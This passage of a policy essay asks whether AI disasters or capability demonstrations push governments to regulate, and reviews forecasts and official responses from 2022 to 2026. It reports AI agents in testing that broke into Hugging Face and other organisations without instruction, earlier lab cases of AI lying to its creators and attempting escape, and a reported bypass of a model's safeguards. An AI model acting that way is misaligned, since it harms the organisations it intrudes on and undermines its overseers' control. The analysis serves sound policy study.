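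The point about blame is useful because it implies that some disasters will lead to restrictions and others won't. Three Mile Island supports it less than lc suggests, since American utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Rob Bensinger replied that lc's title was too confident. He thought a disaster could plausibly either slow the development of powerful AI or speed it up. He expected a disaster to put a society on a safe course only if the society was already close to one.

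Two other forum users tried to turn a forecast of this kind into a twenty-dollar bet. The bet would apply if a catastrophe immediately killed at least a million people in or near the developed world, and the leaders of the countries with the main AI labs publicly blamed it on an AI system pursuing goals nobody intended. One user gave a better than 75% chance that nearly all dangerous AI research would then stop for at least a month, and a better than 50% chance that it would stop for a year. The other expected that it would not stop for even a month. The terms were unusually clear, but the first user thought it very unlikely that such an event would occur within thirty years and leave them both alive to settle the bet.

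By 2026 the hope had apparently spread to people who run AI companies. In February the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the head of one company had told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports the remark without naming the executive. As a forecast, the remark specifies the size of the disaster but not the country or the kind of regulation.

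### A forecast that capability would be enough

The best-known version of D appeared in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected each new generation of systems to shock people more, until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. He also expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" along the way, perhaps of a system helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, "or something else entirely". He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027.

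Aschenbrenner based this partly on the American response to Covid in the spring of 2020. In early March, the mayor of New York was still urging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. He also cited the atomic bomb. Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led at first to a committee and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. He therefore predicted a slow start, but he gave a date by which it should end.

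He also described the project in some detail. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading labs would merge. But he allowed that they might merge more or less "voluntarily", and that the government's relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing.

Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that the government would take charge of AI research, but his phrase "some form of" project could cover much less. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes Project Stargate, a plan by private companies to build data centres, as looking like a step towards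 what Aschenbrenner expected. Neither a recommendation nor private construction puts the government in charge of AI research, but someone defending the forecast in 2028 could still say that either one fits the phrase.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) before China did, rather than restrain AI development. He thought that people who proposed licensing or safety standards were making a category error. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he puts national security far above the dangers all countries share and doesn't adequately consider a pause. If a government project begins on time, it will confirm that part of his prediction and disappoint anyone who hoped that frightening demonstrations would slow AI down.

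The start of a government AI project also might not show that capability demonstrations caused it. Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spying in American labs would help trigger the project. If officials found spies and watched an alarming demonstration in the same year, it would be hard to tell which had led them to act.

### Doubts that an alarm would sound

Seven years before Aschenbrenner's forecast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make people agree that it was time to act. He started from an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored the smoke.

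Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group hesitate to react to smoke because they fear looking foolish, even when they think they know what it means. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He thought there was no such alarm for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his view that people who wait will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case won't act "until after it's essentially over".

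Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about capability demonstrations, since his examples of things people might mistake for an alarm are displays of ability. His claim that people won't agree on a threshold has held up fairly well, since AI systems beat people at chess and Go without creating a consensus that AGI was near. His claim about the fear of embarrassment has held up less well. According to Aschenbrenner, AGI went during 2023 from a topic people hesitated to be associated with to the subject of Senate hearings. Apparently people can lose their fear of looking foolish without agreeing on a signal that AGI is near.

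Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, made the main case against H in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res 2022), which he posted under his forum name on 6 October 2022. He recalled that early in 2021 he had told people worried about AI to treat the aftermath of COVID-19 as a practice run. He said that if they couldn't get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, they wouldn't get governments to coordinate on AI.

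Soares thought the ban should have been far easier to win than government action on AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do the work, often with public money, and the world had just been through a pandemic. AI had enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe was more abstract. Despite real effort, campaigners for the ban had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that anyone who still expected governments to respond sensibly to a warning shot had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

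Some replies to Soares pointed out that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. For example, they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, although many states had strong reasons to want them. One commenter put the remaining hope of sane government behaviour on AI at perhaps 10%. Another recalled research suggesting that countries find it easy to ban things nobody wants very much, which is discouraging for AI. Others said that a warning shot might matter mainly by persuading AI companies to adopt better safety techniques, which could happen without government action.

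Soares and Aschenbrenner draw opposite lessons from COVID-19 because they look at different government responses. Aschenbrenner looks at the enormous sums governments spent once hospitals were filling up, and Soares looks at how much less they did to prevent the next outbreak. An AI incident that lasts a day would give governments little emergency to manage, so Soares's comparison seems closer. An AI danger that visibly grew from week to week might draw a response more like that of spring 2020.

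By 2025 the doubters had some evidence about AI itself. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. Systems had since done both in laboratory tests, and the response had been "a collective shrug". The supplement suggests that the escape attempts were easy to dismiss because they were rare and happened in contrived situations, and that the next, slightly better attempt would no longer be news.

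On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system wouldn't make the clumsy mistakes that give people a second chance. A warning shot would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians might use a minor disaster to ban superintelligence, much as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001.

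The supplement gives a convincing reason to prepare, but its forecast is hard to test because inaction, a foolish reaction and an outright ban would all fit it. It also notes that by August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, although there was little coordination between countries. This complicates Soares's practice run, because a critic could say that there was a response to COVID-19 but it came late.

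Some campaigners for a pause in AI development also argued that they could not rely on a disaster to win support for it. For example, an AI system that controls intensive-care machines might kill several thousand patients in different hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have lost interest or settled on another explanation. On this view, an incident persuades only people who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to persuade people before one happens.

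That is plausible, but it lets campaigners explain any failure by saying the public wasn't prepared. They could test the idea by surveying several countries before an incident and predicting a stronger response to it in those where more people understand the risk.

### What past disasters led to

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general explanation of why shocks so often fail to produce laws. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on interviews with people in and around the American government about health and transport policy. He argued that major change becomes possible when three things come together:

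- People recognise a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a striking statistic.
- Specialists have already worked out a solution that looks feasible.
- The politics are favourable, for instance because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office.

Kingdon called these three the problem, policy and political streams, and used the term "policy window" for the brief opportunity when they meet. Someone still has to use that opportunity. Policy entrepreneurs, as he called these people, often spend years promoting a solution while waiting for a problem to attach it to. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream, so if no bill is ready or a powerful industry is opposed, the window can close before anything passes.

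Four crises often cited in discussions of AI suggest how this works for international agreements. The Three Mile Island accident led to better training and emergency planning in the United States, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body in December 1979. Other countries studied the accident, but it led to no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and Americans could fix the failures it exposed on their own.

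A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had acknowledged the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

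In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Industry resisted regulation for about ten years. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations, the chemical company DuPont supported controls as it saw a market for substitutes, and the Reagan administration wanted a strong treaty. The ozone hole is the closest of the four to D, because it revealed a danger before most people had felt any harm.

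COVID-19 did far more damage than the other three, but countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025. It binds the countries that ratify it but has no direct means of enforcement. The United States stayed out, and negotiators had not yet settled how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses.

The comparison suggests five conditions for an international agreement: a trusted institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests favour cooperation, and a solution is ready. Three of these closely match H's assumptions that people attribute the harm to AI, that a measure is ready, and that no stronger pressure opposes it. In 2025 AI met few of the conditions. Investigators would have struggled to trace a failure to its cause, no international body for AI had the standing of the International Atomic Energy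 Agency, and the United States and China were competing. Anyone applying the list would have expected narrow reactions to particular incidents before any treaty.

Four cases are very little evidence for five conditions, though, because five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases show at most four of those combinations. Favourable politics alone would separate Chernobyl and the ozone hole from the other two cases, and analysts usually judge whether the politics were favourable after they know what happened. A clear cause may not be necessary, because scientists were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

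### How definite the predictions were

| Forecast | Event | Who responds | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Any sign that AGI is near | People generally | No agreement that it is time to act | Until it is too late |
| Reply to Kokotajlo, 2020 | AI systems steal, threaten or desert | Most people | They see a serious problem | None |
| lc, 2022 | Millions of deaths blamed on a company's AI lab | United States | Near shutdown, or at least heavy regulation | None |
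| Soares, 2022 | A warning shot | Governments | Little improvement | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Shocking advances and demonstrations | United States | Some form of government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 |
| Executive quoted by NDTV, 2026 | A disaster on Chernobyl's scale | Governments | Regulation | None |

None of these forecasters stated a result that would prove them wrong. Aschenbrenner came closest among those who expected a response, and Soares among those who doubted there would be one. Aschenbrenner's dates imply that he will have been wrong if no project exists by the end of 2028. Soares's practice-run argument implies that governments won't coordinate on AI while they can't even ban gain-of-function research, so a strong international AI agreement without such a ban would count against him.

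The predicted responses are even vaguer than the dates. People say that an incident will "galvanise" governments or make them "wake up", which could mean a hearing, a pledge or a statute. Suppose a deadly accident led to a hearing and a pledge but no binding measure. Someone who predicted that governments would wake up could claim success, while someone who predicted a law would have to admit failure, even though the two might have thought they agreed before the accident.

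The historical precedents are ambiguous in the same way. Three Mile Island was a successful warning shot for lc, who was interested in American regulation, but a failure for anyone hoping for a treaty. Chernobyl led to binding treaties that required countries to report accidents that might affect their neighbours and arranged for help afterwards, but did not limit the building of reactors. The executive probably had something stronger in mind than an AI equivalent of these treaties, which might oblige governments to report dangerous incidents but leave companies free to train whatever they liked.

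The doubters' prediction was also easier to get right, because legislatures pass few major laws and most accidents lead to none. By Mayo's standard of severity, Soares would therefore earn little credit for being right about one year without a major law. He would earn more if an incident met lc's conditions, many people expected a law, and governments did nothing.

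## What governments did after AI demonstrations and incidents, 2022 to 2026

By early December 2026 no AI incident had killed people on the scale that lc or the unnamed executive had in mind, so their forecasts remain untested. But AI companies had released several startling systems, and AI had caused or contributed to smaller harms. Governments' responses to these systems and harms are evidence about both H, which concerns visible harm, and D, which concerns capability demonstrations.

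Binding measures differ in how restrictive they are. A subpoena only requires a company to hand over documents, while an export control can take its product off the market.

An event can also easily get credit for government actions it did not cause. If officials name the event as their reason, the link is fairly secure. If they only act soon after it, something else may have prompted them. If an earlier law had already set the date, the event does not explain the timing.

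### ChatGPT and the first safety summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first binding response came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority used its existing powers to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and age checks. The order named ChatGPT, so ChatGPT clearly prompted it, but the regulator was concerned about privacy and children rather than what more powerful systems might do.

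China's internet regulator published draft rules for public chatbots in April 2023, and a softer final version took effect in August. ChatGPT probably hastened the rules, since Chinese companies were rushing to release their own chatbots. But the regulator had issued rules on AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, so China might well have regulated chatbots anyway.

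The United States began with a Senate hearing in May 2023. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their systems before release. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies training the largest models report their safety-test results to the government. The requirement was binding, but it gave officials no power to block a release.

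The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that by revoking it, his administration discarded tools for detecting the kind of risk that alarmed it a year later.

In the same week as Biden's order, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised only to cooperate and to meet again. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, which test models that companies agree to share but cannot block their release. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the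 American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

ChatGPT's release was one of several events that led to the summit. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Still, few heads of government had shown much interest in such dangers before ChatGPT.

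The EU's AI Act was only partly a response to ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so Europe was already going to get a binding AI law. ChatGPT's success then helped persuade legislators to write stronger duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024. Its timetable applied those duties from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

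### Harm with identifiable victims

Some of the quickest binding responses followed harms that few people would call warning shots. Two American teenagers killed themselves, one in 2024 and the other in 2025, after long conversations with chatbots, and their parents sued the companies. In October 2025 California's governor signed a law that one of the mothers had campaigned for. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

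In spring 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would bar minors from using AI companions. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that technology companies widely opposed the bill, while parents of children harmed by chatbots supported it. A committee vote does not make a bill law, but this one suggests that harm can lead legislators to support a bill even when the industry opposes it.

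Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster still. In January 2026 they blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, once the company promised safeguards.

These cases support a narrow form of H. The victims were known, few people doubted that a chatbot was involved, and the remedies addressed harm that had already happened. Forecasts about warning shots depend on officials believing that something worse is coming, but officials didn't need to believe that to act in these cases.

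### Two cyberattacks that changed little

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It said that AI had carried out most of the campaign and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. A House committee questioned an Anthropic official at a hearing in December, but no binding measure followed.

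Federal policy moved the other way. On 11 December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and by spring the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, as Transformer reports. The president had wanted to override state laws well before Anthropic's disclosure, so the disclosure didn't cause the order, but it evidently didn't deter him either.

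New York's governor signed a law on the safety of advanced AI that same December, though the legislature had approved the bill in June. California had adopted a similar law in September, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws are binding, but neither legislature passed its bill in response to the espionage campaign.

The hacking of Mexican government agencies drew even less response. In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that an unknown person had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in. No government appears to have adopted a binding measure because of it. The case is a weak test of H because officials who don't accept that the harm occurred can hardly blame AI for it.

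### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected firms, such as Apple, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, so they could strengthen their defences. Three days after the announcement, according to an essay on longform.social, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks.

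Mythos was much closer to a pure capability demonstration than the espionage campaign, because officials were reacting to what it could do before anyone had used it to cause a known disaster. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls Mythos "the first model to trigger panic" and reports that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

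Around the end of April the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Transformer points out that the request had no legal force, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. Officials reportedly feared that the model's abilities would reach people who would misuse them. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government, a concern that reflects the government's interests as a customer and has little to do with restraint.

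The administration then drafted an executive order on early access to such models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, but some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

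The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places obligations on federal agencies but not on developers. Agencies must strengthen their own cyber defences, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government to assess a model and may give the government early access to it, and one clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. By the standard used here, the order is not a binding measure on developers.

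The evidence that Mythos led to the order is good, though not conclusive. President Trump mentioned new security concerns in the order without naming the model. But he had revoked his predecessor's order and resisted regulation for more than a year, so he probably wouldn't have signed this one without some new reason. In its note on Mondaq, the law firm calls the arrival of highly capable models the catalyst, and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the process to Anthropic's announcement in April.

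### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the government used a different law to require a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

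The directive was the most restrictive federal act of the period, and it was binding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but was complying. Fable 5 had been on general release to hundreds of millions of people.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees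 in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

Officials did not publicly explain what had prompted the letter. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic believed the directive rested on one narrow technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Nobody had shown it any resulting harm.

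If that account is right, the directive supports D. Officials withdrew a commercial product because someone had shown them what it could do, even though the developer considered the demonstration unimpressive. The main complication is that the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic and had designated it a supply-chain risk, so officials may have treated it more harshly than they would another company.

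OpenAI's experience the same month counts somewhat against that suspicion. The government asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with organisations that officials had approved. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI complied but said this was not how it preferred to release models. This was only a request, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

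Neither restriction lasted long. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos licence requirement. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

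The government lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 on 8 July, after CAISI had tested the model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The framework for early access remained. Companies could decline to take part, but they now knew that the Commerce Department might use export controls against them. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the framework a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

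### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations during them. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September.

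Legal officials responded first. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure, fifteen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. A House subcommittee also sent a letter about the breach that month. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's opened an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September.

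The Hugging Face incident clearly prompted these inquiries, since the officials named it. The subpoenas are also binding, so a believer in H could count them as a success under the definition used here. But they require OpenAI only to produce evidence and do not restrict what it can train or release. An investigation could eventually lead to penalties or a court order, under laws that predate the breach.

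Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June. The agent had not reached any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government, but he did not announce a binding measure at the same time.

OpenAI restrained itself more than any government did that autumn. On 26 September it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. A company can reverse such decisions at will, and OpenAI resumed training in October.

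### The White House accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a four-point agreement on independent audits and internal controls. The United States would continue to rely on self-regulation, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

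The agreement is "morally binding", which means it is not binding in the ordinary sense. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* before the White House had released the text. The accord is similar in form to the promises that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023, which also included outside testing and had no penalty for breaking them.

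The White House kept working on the accord. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the original accord had lacked. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and to aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

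The dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word, but the accord is still "nonbinding", according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan notes that the companies set no date for completing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never finishes one.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the Hugging Face breach. By late September officials had also heard about the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google and the one in Australia. Anthropic had separately reported that people had tried to use its models to develop biological weapons. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes growing pressure for regulation that month, with little agreement about what it should be. AI companies were also saying they would welcome restrictions.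 The incidents very likely helped bring about the accord, but nobody can say which of them mattered most.

The administration therefore used export controls against models that had caused no known harm, but responded to actual break-ins with a voluntary agreement. This is some evidence against the expectation that harm would move governments more than demonstrations would. However, it comes from only one government, and the break-ins did little visible damage.

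### Europe's enforcement powers

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators had set that date in 2024, and the duties themselves had applied since 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither the powers nor the duties were a response to the disclosure, so they are not evidence for H.

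In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

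The Commission may go further and formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

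The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers had already disputed the Act's scope in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission does fine either company, believers in H could fairly claim that an incident triggered a binding penalty, although the law allowing the penalty had other origins.

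### The midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. Members had introduced AI bills after the summer's incidents, but by early December none appears to have become a federal law binding the leading developers. The new majority may pass such a law, though President Trump could veto it.

The Hugging Face breach probably does not explain the election result. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters could care about these issues without having heard of an AI agent escaping from a test. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

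### The record in brief

| Event | Government response | Binding on developers? | Evidence that the event caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italian data order, March 2023 | Yes, but ChatGPT returned after about four weeks | Strong: the regulator named ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | Chinese rules for public chatbots, August 2023 | Yes | Moderate: China was already regulating AI-generated media |
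| ChatGPT | US executive order, October 2023 | Yes, a duty to report, until January 2025 | Moderate: GPT-4 and researchers' warnings also came first |
| ChatGPT | Bletchley declaration and safety institutes, November 2023 | No | Moderate, for the same reasons |
| ChatGPT | Stronger EU duties for general-purpose models, 2024 | Yes | Partial: the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 |
| Teenagers' deaths, 2024 and 2025 | California law on companion chatbots, October 2025 | Yes | Strong: a bereaved mother campaigned for it |
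| Sexual images made with Grok, January 2026 | Temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Yes | Strong: both governments acted within weeks and gave this reason |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | House hearing, December 2025 | No | Strong for the hearing; New York's December law had passed the legislature in June |
| Hacking of Mexican agencies, disclosed February 2026 | No known new measure | No | Not applicable |
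| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Request to limit access, then the order of 2 June | No | Good: a sharp change of policy within two months |
| Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Export-control directive, 12 to 30 June | Yes | Fairly good: officials gave no details and were already in dispute with Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Request for a staged release | No | Good: a source cited its "Mythos-like" capability |
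| Hugging Face breach, disclosed July 2026 | Letters from a House subcommittee and fifteen states; subpoenas from Alabama and California | Subpoenas only, for documents | Strong: officials named the breach |
| Hugging Face breach and later incidents | White House accord, September; deadlines, December | No | Moderate: several incidents and other pressures coincided |
| Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents | EU information requests, October; formal investigations reportedly planned | No new limits on developers so far | Strong for the requests, none for the enforcement powers |
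| The year's AI incidents | Democratic victory in the November midterms | No | Weak: campaigns on AI centred on other issues |

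## How each side explained the governments' response

In the autumn of 2026, people disagreed about whether governments had responded. In *AI*, a newsletter post about governments "Frozen in the AI Headlights", Parekh (2026) wrote that they were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". The post was published on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord. Eight days later, Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) described the European Union, the United States and China as "reining in AI".

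Both descriptions can be accurate, because "response" means something different in each. Parekh was summarising a New York Times article based on more than twenty interviews, and he mostly meant new laws limiting what developers may do. By that standard Washington had done very little. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had drafted a bill in April to require safety tests, but five months later it was stuck, along with dozens of others. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told the Times that "there are no adults in this room".

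People who saw a burst of activity counted almost any official act. Euronews, in its headline, treated pledges as one way of reining in AI. Law firms count inquiries too, since their clients have to answer them. In November WilmerHale told companies to expect more oversight from Congress and to prepare for questions early in the new year. In an early August briefing, another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), listed the Hugging Face breach alongside New York's one-year moratorium on permits for data centres, a measure unrelated to AI agents escaping from tests. A count of regulatory news can also include steps backwards. Parekh notes, for example, that Europe had delayed some of the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems.

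The two senses give especially different results for American controls on new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls these controls a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published the framework behind them. Someone counting statutes would find no response, but a company waiting for permission to release a model would say the government had responded.

The two readings of the British government's response are nearly the same. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government that wants to be seen as leading the world on AI rules but can't settle how strict they should be. After the July attacks, GlobalCapital complained in *The UK needs better AI governance* that no regulatory framework was expected soon.

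The Hugging Face breach can't explain all the activity either. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) reports that speakers at a Dublin conference were discussing a "regulatory spring" in June, several weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Why earlier incidents changed so little

People who expected harm to make governments act had to explain why the espionage campaign of November 2025 led only to a hearing. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, considers two excuses: that the AI was not fully autonomous because human operators still guided it, and that the harm was too small for the public to notice. Tetlock's experts often defended their predictions in the same way, by saying that the conditions for them had not been met.

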